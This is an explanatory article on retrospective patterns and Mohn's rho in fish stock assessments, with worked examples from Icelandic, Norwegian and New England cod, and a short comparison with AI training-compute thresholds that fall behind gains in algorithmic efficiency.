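# Retrospective Patterns in Fish Stock Assessments and Their Lessons for AI Compute Thresholds

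## What a stock assessment estimates and what a compute threshold depends on

A stock assessment is a statistical model that estimates the size of a fish population and the fishing pressure on it. Governments use the result to set catch limits. When new data arrive, analysts run the model again, and the estimates for past years change. In some fisheries the estimates change in the same direction for years, usually downward, and the stock turns out to have been smaller than managers believed when they set the limit. Fisheries scientists call such a systematic shift a retrospective pattern, and they have worked for decades to measure, explain and correct for it.

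AI compute thresholds may face a related difficulty. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training an AI model, above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. A model can be more capable while staying under the threshold if developers turn computation into capability more efficiently. Researchers can estimate that efficiency only after the fact and with wide margins of error. It is still unclear whether their estimates also err in one direction, so the comparison with fisheries needs testing.

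### Reconstructing a year class

Direct and reasonably certain measurements of a fish stock's absolute abundance are exceptionally rare, according to *The good practices of practicable alchemy in the stock assessment continuum* (Cope, 2023), so scientists work from indirect evidence. ICES, the intergovernmental body that gives scientific advice on fisheries in the Northeast Atlantic, lists three main sources: landings at ports, fishers, and surveys by research vessels (ICES, 2014).

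Landing records usually give the weight of the catch rather than the number of fish, so government samplers measure part of the catch on the dock and take otoliths, ear bones whose growth rings show a fish's age. Analysts use these samples to work out how many fish of each age the fleet landed. Research vessels tow a standard net in the same way every year, and the average catch per tow shows whether the stock has grown or shrunk, but not how big it is. Cooper's *A Guide to Fisheries Stock Assessment* gives the example of a 5 percent rise in such an index, which could mean that a stock grew from 100,000 tons to 105,000 or from 100 million to 105 million. Catch records help analysts estimate the stock's absolute size.

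An age-structured model ties this evidence together by following each year class, meaning all the fish born in one year. Migration aside, a year class can only shrink, and two rates govern how fast. Fishing mortality (F) is the rate at which fish die from fishing. Natural mortality (M) is the rate at which they die from everything else. Both are instantaneous rates, which act continuously on however many fish remain, so that

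N(next year) = N(this year) × e^−(F + M)

where N is the number of fish alive at the start of the year. An F of 0.2, with no other deaths, removes 18.1 percent of the fish over a year and not 20, because the rate bears on a dwindling number. Catch data carry information about F. Natural deaths mostly happen out of sight, and M often enters the model as an assumption. For the cod around Iceland, the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute (2026), the body that assesses the country's fish stocks, had no direct information on M and set it at 0.2 for every age.

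Analysts multiply the number of fish at each age by the average weight of a fish that age and by the share that are mature, then add the results for all ages. The total is the spawning stock biomass (SSB), the weight of all the mature fish in the stock. Some assessments count only the females.

### Why old years settle and the last year does not

The logic is easiest to follow in virtual population analysis, a type of model that starts in the present and works backward. NOAA Fisheries' *Stock Assessment Model Descriptions* presents the method as a way to estimate how big each year class must have been to support the catches that came out of it. A manual from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives a simple version of the backward step, which treats all fishing as if it happened in the middle of the year:

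N(this year) = N(next year) × e^M + catch × e^(M/2)

The first term projects the survivors back to the start of the year, and the second adds the fish that boats caught. The exponentials account for the fish that died naturally in the meantime.

To start this chain of sums, the analyst has to estimate the number of survivors today. In an invented example, a year class has one million fish at age three, M is 0.2, and a fleet catches a third of the fish present each midsummer. After one season the boats have landed about 302,000 fish and about 546,000 remain. An analyst who believes that twice as many remain will reconstruct an original year class of 1.67 million, which is 67 percent too high. After six seasons only about 26,000 fish are left. The same doubling error then produces a reconstruction of 1.09 million, which is only 9 percent too high, because most of the year class has by then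 either been recorded as landed or died of natural causes.

How quickly it fades depends on how hard the fleet fishes. The table shows how much doubling the survivor count inflates the estimate of the original year class, in the example above and in a lightly fished variant.

| Fishing seasons on record | Fleet takes a third of the fish each year | Fleet takes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% too high | 90% too high |
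| 3 | 30% too high | 73% too high |
| 6 | 9% too high | 53% too high |

FAO makes the same point with a longer-lived fish. The survivors at age 12 still account for 22 percent of the estimated original year class when fishing causes a fifth of all deaths, but for very little when it causes four fifths. A settled estimate can also be wrong, because the backward calculation takes the catches and M as given. If boats landed more fish than they reported, or if M has risen, the estimates for past years converge on the wrong number.

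Convergence does not improve the estimate for the terminal year, the last year of data in the assessment. If the analyst doubles the assumed number of survivors, the terminal-year estimate doubles. All the year classes alive in that year are incomplete, and the youngest have passed through only a few surveys. Analysts use survey indices to estimate the number of survivors, but a single survey can mislead. In Iceland's spring survey of 2019, the cod born in 2014 and 2015 were about as numerous as the long-term average for their ages. In the 2020 survey they were at roughly half that average. In 2021 the fish born in 2015 were well above average in both the survey and the catches. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute now thinks that cod probably migrated in from Greenland, and in 2025 it added a term to the model to account for them. Its biomass estimates for 2021 and the following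 years rose notably as a result.

Iceland uses a different type of model, a statistical catch-at-age model. These models nearly always run forward from an early year and allow for errors in the catch data. Cooper notes that their estimates are least precise for the earliest years, so the convergence in the table occurs only in backward models. But data on recent year classes are just as incomplete in forward models. Forward models also produce revisions in one direction, according to *Report of the Retrospective Working Group* (Legault, 2009), which summarizes a US government working group's research on the problem.

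### How an overestimate reaches the catch limit

Managers need to know how many fish there are now, so the least settled number in the assessment is the one they use. A harvest control rule is a pre-agreed formula that turns it into a catch limit. In its simplest form,

catch limit = target harvest rate × estimated biomass

This formula includes no check on the biomass estimate. Suppose a stock holds 100,000 tonnes and the target is to catch 20 percent a year. The limit should be 20,000 tonnes. If the assessment overestimates the stock by 25 percent, at 125,000 tonnes, the limit will also be 25 percent too high, at 25,000 tonnes, and a fleet that catches exactly its limit will take a quarter of the stock.

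*A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach* (Huynh, Legault and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule for New England groundfish, which has this form but uses a target F in place of the harvest rate. It also explains that catches that followed the advice can look too high a few years later, because newer assessments give lower estimates of past biomass.

Iceland sets its annual catch limit for cod by averaging the previous year's limit with 20 percent of the estimated biomass of cod aged four and older. For the 2026/2027 fishing year, that biomass was 997,633 tonnes, and 20 percent of it is 199,527 tonnes. Averaging this with the previous limit of 203,822 tonnes gives 201,674 tonnes, the limit advised in the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *COD Gadus morhua* (2026). Because of the averaging, only half the effect of a new overestimate reaches the limit in the first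 year. If the overestimate persists, three quarters of the effect is present by the second year, and eventually nearly all of it.

Something like this has happened in Iceland, on a modest scale. A 2021 review of the cod model lowered the biomass estimates for recent years by about 20 percent, which meant that the fleet had been taking a larger share of the stock than the rule intended. Current estimates of the harvest rate are 22.1 percent for 2018, 23.8 percent for 2019 and 26.2 percent for 2020. Part of the excess arose because catches have also run about 5 percent over the limits in recent years. The Institute judges the resulting rates to be within the range it expected from simulations of the rule. In each of the past three years, however, it has revised its biomass estimates upward.

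Overestimating and underestimating a stock are not equally harmful. If an assessment is too low, the fleet forgoes catch, but many of the fish it leaves behind will still be there next year and may have spawned. If the assessment is too high, the fleet removes fish that the stock needed for spawning. Legault warns that a stock can become depleted while its assessments indicate that managers are meeting their targets.

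### What a fixed compute threshold leaves out

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is a convenient stand-in for capability in a legal rule because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and developers can calculate the total from their hardware and running time. The European Union's AI Act already uses it this way.

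Compute is a loose stand-in for capability because capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Algorithmic efficiency improves with better model designs, training methods and data, so the word "algorithmic" is somewhat misleading. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so the developer can reach the old capability with less compute or get a more capable model with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took the same amount of training compute as the company's 2020 model GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

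To put both ingredients on one scale, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If efficiency has improved tenfold since the reference date, a training run of 10^24 FLOP now counts as 10^25. This formula is a simplification because it assumes the same gain for small and large training runs, when some improvements may help large runs more.

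A threshold fixed in FLOP does not account for the second factor, efficiency. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency grows by 3× a year, a round number from within the wide range of published estimates. A developer who stays just under the threshold has an effective compute of about 10^25 FLOP when the law takes effect. The same number of operations gives an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.7 × 10^26 after three, so the law permits more capable models each year. To hold the permitted capability steady, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by three every year, lowering it to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. That requires an estimate of how fast efficiency is growing, and leaving the threshold unchanged has the same effect as estimating no growth.

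### Two limits that can be too loose

A catch limit and a compute threshold both restrict something that people can measure, tonnes of fish or numbers of operations, in order to manage something they can only infer: the stock still in the water, or the capability that a given amount of compute will produce. Evidence about the inferred quantity arrives late, and estimates of it change as more comes in. In both cases the dangerous error is the one that makes the limit too loose, which means overestimating biomass in a fishery and underestimating the growth of efficiency in AI. The opposite errors also do harm, by keeping boats in port or by imposing duties and prohibitions on developers whose models are less capable than those the law was meant to cover.

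Under the simple harvest rule, an overestimate of biomass inflates that year's catch limit by the same percentage, whereas an error in the assumed growth rate of efficiency compounds. If a regulator lowers the compute threshold each year on the assumption that efficiency doubles, but it triples, a model at the threshold has 1.5 times the intended effective compute after one year and 3.4 times after three. However, a threshold set too high doesn't deplete a resource the way overfishing depletes the stock that supplies next year's catch.

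A larger difference is in the evidence. For many fish stocks, scientists can compare the original estimate for a given year with a later estimate for the same year based on more data, and see whether the original was too high or too low. The lessons from fisheries carry over only if estimates of efficiency growth also err in a consistent direction, starting low and rising as evidence accumulates.

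## Measuring the revisions with Mohn's rho

Analysts rerun an assessment without the latest data to see whether its estimates shift in one direction. They summarize the shift in a single number, Mohn's rho, which R. Mohn published in 1999 in a study of a cod fishery and simulated data. Fisheries scientists already knew of the problem by then, and Legault lists earlier reports going back to a 1981 paper on pilchard off southwest Africa.

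### Peeling a model

The analyst first fits the model to all the data, say through 2025. This full model estimates SSB for every year. The analyst then deletes the 2025 data and refits the model, which produces what is called a peel. Its terminal year is 2024, so its estimate for 2024 uses no later data. Deleting the 2024 data as well gives a peel that ends in 2023, and the analyst usually continues until there are five or seven peels.

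The next step is to compare each peel's terminal-year estimate with the full model's estimate for the same year. Let B(y | y) be the estimate of SSB in year y from data through year y, and B(y | Y) the estimate for that same year from data through Y, the last year in the full model. With n peels,

rho = (1/n) × Σ [B(y | y) − B(y | Y)] / B(y | Y)

where the sum runs over the peels' terminal years, from Y − n to Y − 1. The table works through an invented stock, with SSB in thousands of tonnes.

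| Terminal year of peel | Peel's estimate | Full model's estimate for that year | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 104 | 80 | 0.30 |
| 2021 | 95 | 76 | 0.25 |
| 2022 | 91 | 70 | 0.30 |
| 2023 | 79.2 | 66 | 0.20 |
| 2024 | 75 | 60 | 0.25 |

The relative differences add up to 1.30, and dividing by five gives a rho of 0.26. On average, the first estimate for a year was 26 percent higher than the full model's estimate, so adding later data lowered the first estimates by about a fifth.

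A positive rho for biomass means that estimates fall as data accumulate, and a negative rho means they rise. For fishing mortality (F), the signs usually reverse. If the stock is smaller than first estimated, the same landings were a larger share of it, so F rises and its rho is negative. When the terminal year's catch is not yet available, the estimate of F for that year is very uncertain. According to Breivik, Aldrin and colleagues (2023) in *Detecting significant retrospective patterns in state space fish stock assessment*, ICES working groups then commonly compare estimates for the year before.

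The table omits the full model's estimate for 2025 because there is no later fit to compare it with. Managers use this estimate to set the next catch limit, but rho indicates how it is likely to be revised only if the past pattern continues.

An average can also hide what happened in individual years. If the five differences had been 0.30, −0.25, 0.20, −0.30 and 0.05, rho would be zero, although the estimates moved about as much as in the table. Legault describes such a case as noise rather than a retrospective pattern. If one peel were 130 percent too high and the other four matched the full model exactly, rho would be 0.26 again. Analysts therefore also draw a retrospective plot, which overlays the biomass curves from all the peels on the full model's curve. A plot can mislead too, especially when biomass has risen or fallen steeply in recent years, so Legault shows Georges Bank haddock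 twice, once in tons and once as percentage differences from the full model.

### Sums, averages and the number of peels

Legault gives Mohn's 1999 statistic as a sum, not an average. For the invented stock, the sum would be 1.30. A sum grows with the number of peels even if the typical revision stays the same, so a figure from five peels is not comparable with one from seven. The averaged form avoids this problem and is now in general use. Magnusson defines rho as a mean in *Calculate Mohn's rho, the average relative bias of retrospective estimates*, the documentation for a function in ICES's software. Breivik and colleagues also credit the averaged formula to Mohn. Readers of older reports therefore need to check which version "Mohn's rho" refers to.

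Legault's working group also used a variant, the "Woods Hole rho", which compares every year in each peel, not only the terminal year. For a 25-year assessment, this can require 300 comparisons, whereas Mohn's rho with seven peels requires only seven. The group found no important differences between the two measures in any of its analyses.

The standard number of peels is five at ICES and seven at the Northeast Fisheries Science Center, the US government laboratory that assesses New England's stocks. Magnusson bases the software's default of five on ICES guidelines from 2018. In *Retrospective forecasting*, Brooks and Legault (2016) removed one to seven years of data from New England assessments, and Huynh and colleagues also removed up to seven. The numbers appear to be conventions. The *Retrospective Pattern Advice Document*, which a working group of the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries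 Commission drafted after meeting in 2023, gives both standards but no reason for the difference. It leaves the choice to the analysts, who are to consider the species' life history and the form of the model. It also cites a finding by Miller and Legault that rho often stabilizes after five peels.

Using more peels makes the average less sensitive to any one year, but the extra peels rest on less data and may reach back to before the problem began. Suppose the invented stock had two more peels, ending in 2018 and 2019, and both agreed exactly with the full model. Rho would drop from 0.26 to 0.19, even though the five most recent comparisons had not changed.

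### Peels and published assessments

Legault distinguishes a within-model analysis, which is the peeling described above, from a historical one, which compares the final assessments of successive years as scientists issued them. In peeling, only the number of years of data changes. Between published assessments, scientists may also have corrected old data, changed the model's settings or switched to another type of model, and any of these can shift the estimates. A peel that ends in 2020 therefore does not reproduce the assessment that scientists published with data through 2020.

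For Icelandic cod, a comparison of published assessments would include the jump in biomass estimates that followed the introduction of a migration term in 2025. Peels of the current model may not show that jump, because each peel refits a model that already includes the term.

The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission gives another case, an unnamed species that lives for about 30 years. All five peels fell within the confidence intervals of the current assessment, but the last major published assessment's estimate of SSB for 2017 lay just outside the current 95 percent interval for that year.

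Legault considers the historical comparison more important for managers, because it concerns the numbers on which they acted. ICES's *Call for participants to workshop on catch forecasts from biased assessments (WKFORBIAS)* (2019) also describes the problem in terms of revisions from one year's assessment to the next, which ICES would normally expect to vary at random but which run consistently one way for a number of stocks. Peeling is better for diagnosis, because if estimates shift when only the number of years has changed, the newer data do not fit with the older data under that model's assumptions. The formula for rho works on either kind of comparison, but the results are not interchangeable, and a rho in an assessment report normally comes from peeling.

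### How large a rho is cause for concern

When Legault's report appeared in 2009, there was no accepted value of rho above which an assessment had a retrospective pattern. Analysts looked at the plots and judged by how many years deviated in the same direction. Legault suggested a stricter criterion for a strong pattern, that the uncertainty ranges of the peels should not overlap. Georges Bank yellowtail flounder met this criterion, since its ranges for fishing mortality in 1998 did not overlap once the peels were more than two years apart.

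Hurtado-Ferro, Szuwalski and colleagues (2015) proposed the now widely used numerical bounds in *Looking in the rear-view mirror*. They relied on simulation, where the true size of the stock is known. *ss3sim* (2013) presents software for such experiments. In a typical experiment, the software generates a "true" population from one model, draws imperfect data from it, and fits a second model to those data as an analyst would. The researcher can deliberately give the second model a false assumption and see how this affects its estimates.

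Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues simulated stocks in which natural mortality, growth or selectivity (how likely the gear is to catch fish of different ages or sizes) changed over time, then fitted models that wrongly assumed it was constant. They also varied the species' life history and the history of catches. Even models with correct assumptions could produce a nonzero rho, though it tended to be smaller. The size and sign of rho differed among life histories, as did the effect of each kind of change.

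Their rule of thumb is that rho should lie between −0.15 and 0.20 for long-lived species and between −0.22 and 0.30 for short-lived ones. The Commission puts the dividing line at a maximum age of 15 years. The bounds are wider for overestimates mostly because rho is measured in percentages. If the first estimate is 1.20 times the later one, the relative difference is 0.20, but if the later estimate is 1.20 times the first, the relative difference is −0.17. For a factor of 1.30, the figures are 0.30 and −0.23.

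The invented stock's rho of 0.26 would be a warning sign for a fish that lives 30 years but acceptable for one that lives ten. With the two extra peels, it would be acceptable for both. Two sets of bounds for all species can only be approximate, because rho varied so much with life history in the simulations.

### Whether chance could explain the pattern

Catch samples and surveys contain random error, and so does any rho calculated from them. In the invented example all five differences are positive. The peels are not independent, because they share most of their data and are all compared with the same full model. Chance is therefore more likely to produce five differences with the same sign than five coin tosses with the same result, which happens one time in 16. If the 2025 survey happened to catch too few fish, it would pull down the full model's estimates for several recent years at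 once and push all five differences upward.

Researchers have disagreed about how readily chance produces retrospective patterns. Rajakaruna (2003), in a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, added realistic random errors to the inputs of ADAPT, a form of virtual population analysis, and found that chance alone was highly likely to produce them. Legault's group simulated a stock resembling fluke, a North American flatfish, with purely random noise at the levels estimated for real data. The resulting patterns were minor, far weaker than the one in the actual fluke assessment. When the group added more noise, patterns were still rare and none was strong. The findings may differ partly because Rajakaruna defined a pattern as a trend in the errors, while Legault's group looked at the size of the revisions. Both results are compatible with noise often producing a short run of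 revisions in one direction but seldom a run of large ones.

Breivik and colleagues argue that no fixed interval can settle the matter, because the spread of rho under pure chance depends on the particular data and the particular model. They propose working out that spread for each assessment separately. Their case studies use SAM, a state-space model, which treats the true numbers of fish and the true fishing mortality as hidden quantities that vary partly at random from year to year. The test asks whether a model fitted to the older data could plausibly have generated the last five years of data. It has four steps:

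1. Fit the model to the data that end five years before the terminal year. Draw a starting population and level of fishing mortality at random from the range that the fit supports.
2. Run that population forward for five years with the model's own equations, including their random variation. For the size of each new year class, pick at random from the past estimates.
3. Generate the catch and survey data that such a population would have yielded, with measurement error.
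4. Add these invented data to the real older data, fit the model, peel it five times and calculate rho.

Breivik and colleagues repeated the steps 1,000 times for each stock. The middle 95 percent of the resulting rho values is the acceptance interval. If the rho from the real data falls outside it, the recent data have shifted the estimates more than chance would normally explain. Miller and Legault (2017) had calculated confidence intervals for rho in *Statistical behavior of retrospective patterns*, but they simulated only observation errors, while Breivik and colleagues also simulated the random variation in the stock and the fishery.

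They applied the test to two stocks off Norway. Northeast Arctic cod has a long record, and coastal cod north of 67°N has a much shorter one.

| | Northeast Arctic cod | Norwegian coastal cod |
|---|---|---|
| Years of catch data | 1946–2019 | 1994–2020 |
| Survey series | 4 | 2 |
| 95% interval for SSB, next to −0.15 to 0.20 | Narrower | Wider |
| P value, SSB | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| P value, fishing mortality | 0.62 | 0.20 |
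| P value, recruitment (size of new year classes) | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The P value is the probability of a rho at least as extreme as the observed one if the model is right. None of the six P values is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so neither stock had a significant retrospective pattern. The rule of thumb would be too lenient for Northeast Arctic cod and too strict for coastal cod, even though both are the same species.

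The high P values for Northeast Arctic cod came from a model that scientists had already altered at a review in 2021, partly because they disliked the look of its retrospective plots for fishing mortality. The change removed a correlation between ages in how fishing mortality changes from year to year. Breivik and colleagues restored the correlation and tested the model again. Every estimate of fishing mortality in the last five years fell as data were added, but the P value was 0.1, which they considered only a weak sign that the model was wrong. The acceptance intervals were also slightly wider with the correlation than without it. A change to a model can therefore bring rho closer to zero by limiting how much the estimates can move, without making the model's assumptions more accurate.

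A rho inside the interval is not strong reassurance either. To see how often the test would catch a real problem, Breivik and colleagues introduced errors that grew over the last five years of the simulated data. When natural mortality rose to three times the model's assumed value, the rho for SSB was significant in about 88 percent of simulations for Northeast Arctic cod and 97 percent for coastal cod. In many other cases, the test would probably have missed changes as drastic as a threefold shift in the relationship between survey catches and stock size, or a fall in reported catch to a third of the actual catch. Changing only the amount of random variation did not shift rho in either direction. These detection rates also assume that the model has no other errors, though every real assessment model has some.

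The test is also weak on problems older than five years. Its benchmark is the model fitted to the earlier data, so if natural mortality had already begun to rise, that fit has partly absorbed the change. How well the test then works depends on how the model absorbed it. Legault found that strong patterns typically persist in many stocks, so this situation is likely common.

### Why rho does not measure bias

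Rho compares one estimate with another from the same model. It doesn't measure bias in the statistical sense, which is the average gap between an estimate and the true value, because nobody knows the true biomass of a wild stock. Huynh and colleagues avoid the term "retrospective bias" for this reason, although Magnusson's documentation describes rho as an "average relative bias".

In the invented example, the peel that ends in 2024 estimates SSB at 75,000 tonnes and the full model estimates it at 60,000. If the true figure was 55,000, the new data brought the estimate closer to the truth. If it was 80,000, the first estimate was off by 5,000 tonnes and the revised one is off by 20,000. Rho is the same in both cases. The later estimate is normally preferable because it uses more data, but the extra data do not help if the model's assumptions about them are wrong. In Legault's simulations,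 some downward revisions moved toward the true value and others moved away from it, depending on what had gone wrong and when.

The comparison also shifts every year. Suppose the 2026 data lower the model's estimate for 2024 again, from 60,000 to 50,000 tonnes. The first estimate of 75,000 would then count as 50 percent too high instead of 25 percent, although nobody has learned the true figure.

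A rho of zero does not mean that the estimates are right. Legault notes that an assessment that assumes the wrong natural mortality rate will not produce a retrospective pattern if the assumed and true rates are both constant. The estimates are too high or too low in every year. If a model overestimates biomass by 40 percent in both the peels and the full fit, the two agree and rho is zero.

Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues simulated the stocks, so they knew the true biomass and could check rho against the actual errors. They found that rho was not related to either the sign or the size of the bias in terminal-year biomass. Models with correct assumptions did tend to have a smaller rho, so a large value is still a good reason to suspect the model, but it does not show whether the current estimate is too high or too low.

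## Why the estimates are revised in one direction

A large rho does not show what is wrong with a model or its data. Random error seldom explains a long run of large revisions in one direction, because its effects should roughly balance over many years. If a survey happens to catch too many fish, it inflates that year's estimate, and later surveys lower it. If a survey happens to catch too few, later surveys raise the estimate.

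A long run of downward revisions happens only if an error enters or grows partway through the record. According to Legault, every cause involves a change over time, either in something the model holds constant or in the share of the catch that is recorded. The change also has to last. In his group's simulations, a disturbance of a year or two caused errors in one direction and then the other, while a permanent shift caused errors in only one direction.

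### Deaths that the model leaves out

The effect of rising natural mortality is easiest to see without fishing. Suppose a year class has 1,000 fish at its first survey. The model assumes an M of 0.2, which was correct in the past, and predicts that 549 will be alive after three years. M has in fact risen to 0.4, so only 301 are. Because M is fixed in the model, a smaller year class is the only way to fit the low count. At an M of 0.2, 301 survivors imply that there were 549 fish originally, not 1,000. (The number 549 turns up twice only because the true rate is exactly double the assumed one.)

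The first survey, which indicated 1,000 fish, is still in the data, so the estimate falls in between. The table assumes that the surveys contain no random error and that the model weights them equally, averaging on a logarithmic scale.

| Years since first survey | Fish alive | Original year class implied by that survey alone | Estimate from all surveys so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
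| 1 | 670 | 819 | 905 |
| 2 | 449 | 670 | 819 |
| 3 | 301 | 549 | 741 |

The first estimate of the original year class was correct, but each survey lowers it. At the same time, the model overestimates how many fish are alive now. At an M of 0.2, an original 741 fish would leave 407 after three years, 35 percent more than the 301 that remain. The catch limit depends on the estimate of 407, which a fourth year of data would lower to 368.

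The first estimate was right only because analysts had calibrated the survey on earlier year classes, which died at the assumed rate. If M had been 0.4 all along, the calibration would have contained the same error. The first estimate would then have been too low, and later surveys would have been consistent with it. A constant error in M therefore produces no retrospective pattern.

Legault's group simulated a fished stock in which natural mortality (M) doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 in 1990. Adding more years of data lowered the estimates of spawning stock biomass, whether the model assumed an M of 0.2 or 0.4 throughout. The estimates for the early years were right only when the model assumed 0.2. If a change in M is the cause, the direction of the revisions therefore shows which way M moved, but not which years' estimates are accurate.

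Unreported catch works in much the same way. Suppose a stock of 1,000 fish has no natural deaths, and a fleet lands 200 a year but reports only 100. After three years 400 fish are left, as the survey correctly shows, but the records account for only 300 of the 600 caught. A model that treats the records as complete adds those 300 to the 400 survivors, so its estimate of the original stock falls from 1,000 to 700. The records may also omit fish that crews throw back dead.

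Here too, the error has to change over time. If boats had always hidden half their catch, the whole history would be too low by a similar proportion. When Legault's group left 60 percent of the catch out of the records from 1990 onward, later data lowered the estimates of SSB and raised those of fishing mortality, which Legault describes as the most common combination in real assessments. When the group instead left catch out of only the early records, the revisions went the other way.

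### Changes in what the nets catch

A survey index tracks the size of a stock only if the survey catches a constant share of the fish. This share, called catchability, can change even if the crew fishes the same way with the same net, for instance because more of the stock has moved into the surveyed area. If the survey begins to catch twice as many fish from a stable stock, a model that assumes constant catchability will estimate that the stock has grown. As the year classes pass through the fishery, however, the catches add up to far fewer fish than the survey suggested, and the estimates for those years come down. These revisions move toward the truth, unlike those for the original year class in the mortality example.

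The first estimates do not necessarily improve with time. Legault cites work by an ICES group which found that a retrospective pattern caused by a change in catchability does not fade as data accumulate at the new level. The pattern persists because the early surveys remain in the calibration.

Breivik and colleagues recount that scientists reviewing the Northeast Arctic cod assessment in 2021 found a clear retrospective pattern in SSB. They knew that one survey had expanded its area some years earlier, so they let its catchability differ before and after the expansion, and the pattern disappeared.

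Wrong assumptions about selectivity can have a similar effect. Suppose a model assumes that the fleet catches fish of different ages in fixed proportions, and the boats then move to grounds with more young fish. The extra young fish in the landings look like a large new year class. When that year class grows older, the surveys and the fleet catch only an ordinary number of its fish, and the estimate falls. Simulations by Hurtado-Ferro and colleagues confirm that changes in selectivity can cause retrospective patterns.

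Assumptions about old fish are particularly hard to check. If a fleet lands few of them, either few exist or many avoid the gear. A model with "dome-shaped" selectivity, which declines at older ages, assumes that many avoid it, so its estimate includes fish that nobody catches. *2024 June Management Track Peer Review Panel Report* (Wiedenmann, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2024) discusses such "cryptic biomass" in the assessment of golden tilefish off the eastern United States. The model switches from roughly flat to dome-shaped selectivity in 1987, but the reviewers knew of no independent evidence for the dome. The fishery depends largely on fish under ten years old, and the reviewers warn that spawning biomass could decline rapidly if the older fish in the model do not exist.

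### Several explanations for one pattern

Missing catch and higher natural mortality both remove fish that the model still counts, so they affect the data in similar ways. Legault's group tested whether analysts could tell the causes apart. The group created retrospective patterns in simulated data by changing the catch, natural mortality or survey catchability, then tried to correct each pattern by altering each of the three inputs in turn. All nine combinations removed the pattern, but none brought the estimates closer to the truth. Other methods could sometimes show when the change happened, but none could identify its cause, even in data with almost no noise. An analyst could be sure of recovering the true figures only by correcting the right input in the right years by exactly the right amount.

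The retrospective pattern in Gulf of Maine cod assessments has two main rival explanations. Huynh and colleagues built a model of each and a third that combined them. All three models brought rho below 0.15, but they gave very different estimates of how much fishing the stock could support.

| Explanation | Assumptions | SSB at maximum sustainable yield (tonnes) | Maximum sustainable yield (tonnes a year) |
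|---|---|---|---|
| Missing catch | True catch is 225% of reported catch from 2009; M stays at 0.2 | 67,829 | 9,198 |
| Higher natural mortality | M rises from 0.2 to 0.45 between 1989 and 2007; reported catch is complete | 8,974 | 657 |
| Both | M rises from 0.2 to 0.4 between 1989 and 2004; true catch is 125% of reported catch from 2009 | 14,838 | 1,436 |

If missing catch fully explains the pattern, a recovered stock could yield 14 times as much as it could if natural mortality has risen permanently. With the pattern removed, all three models estimated a higher spawning stock biomass than the official assessments from the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s, and a lower one for the years up to 2018.

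The evidence has not settled whether natural mortality (M) has risen. Huynh and colleagues note that a tagging study supports a higher M. The Northeast Fisheries Science Center's *Gulf of Maine Atlantic cod 2021 Update Assessment Report* (2021) describes past investigations of changes in M as inconclusive and presents two models, one with M fixed at 0.2 and one in which it rises to 0.4. Raising M reduced the retrospective pattern but did not remove it. Rho for spawning stock biomass was 0.73 in the first model and 0.42 in the second. Two years earlier the figures had been 0.52 and 0.29, so the pattern had worsened in both models.

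The two models led to opposite conclusions about overfishing in 2019. Estimated fishing mortality was 144 percent of the limit with M at 0.2 and 98 percent with the rising M. The difference came largely from the correction for the retrospective pattern. Only the model with M at 0.2, which had the larger rho, was corrected, and its estimate before the correction was also slightly below the limit. Both models estimated SSB at 5 percent of its target, so the stock was badly depleted.

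Some fishers and scientists had wondered whether large cod were hiding among rocks where the survey trawl could miss them. NOAA Fisheries' *Are large cod hiding in the Gulf of Maine's rocky bottom?* describes a study suggesting that the trawl seldom catches large cod because there are few of them. That makes an error in survey selectivity a less likely explanation, but the study does not show whether the missing fish died in unrecorded catches or of natural causes.

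For other stocks in the region, a single cause would have to be implausibly large to explain the retrospective pattern. In Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues' *Data-rich but model-resistant* (2023), reproducing strong patterns required missing catch of three to five times the reported catch, or a rise in natural mortality (M) from 0.2 to nearly 1.0. Review panels did not find changes of that size believable. Several smaller changes may have combined, or the models may be missing something else. In another of Legault's simulations, closing an area to fishing produced a pattern in a species that stays in one place, because the survey covered the whole stock while the fleet fished only part of it.

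*Shaping sustainable harvest boundaries for marine populations despite estimation bias* (Goto, Devine and colleagues, 2020) warns that applying a remedy without knowing the cause of the revisions may increase the risk of depletion. Analysts can avoid committing to one explanation by building a model for each suspected cause, or by adjusting the latest estimate for past revisions, but *Rose vs. Rho* (2020) notes that neither approach identifies the actual cause.

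### What state-space models can and cannot fix

If the trouble comes from holding a changing rate constant, one remedy is a state-space model, which lets the rate vary and estimates from the data how much it fluctuates. In the mortality example, an M of 0.2 predicted that 819 fish would be alive after one year, but 670 were. A state-space model can attribute part of the shortfall to poor survival that year, so the estimate of the original year class need not fall as far.

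The Woods Hole Assessment Model (WHAM), now common in the northeastern United States, can let survival, natural mortality, selectivity and survey catchability vary. The Research Track Working Group (2024), which reviewed such models for the region, found in simulations that leaving out real variation in a process could cause large biases, while including variation that was not there usually did little harm. *Enhancing data-limited assessments with random effects* (2023) cites earlier studies in which letting selectivity and catchability vary reduced retrospective patterns.

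A model can fit the data better without identifying why the fish disappeared. The Working Group notes that what a model treats as random variation in survival can include the effects of migration, unspecified deaths and other errors in the model. *Stock Assessment for Eastern Georges Bank Cod*, from Canada's fisheries department (DFO), reports a single rate of fish loss that combines natural mortality with this unexplained variation. The cause matters for forecasts. If the model treats each year's survival as an independent deviation from a fixed average, it will forecast a return to average survival next year, which will be too optimistic if natural mortality has risen permanently.

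The data must also allow the model to distinguish real changes in the stock from measurement error. According to the Working Group, this is generally possible only when measurement error is small compared with the real variation. Outside information sometimes allows a model to estimate more. The group cites a model of northern cod off Canada that estimated both missing catch and natural mortality, but only with limits on how much catch could be missing. The group also planned simulations to compare state-space and traditional models under different causes of retrospective patterns, but could not complete them.

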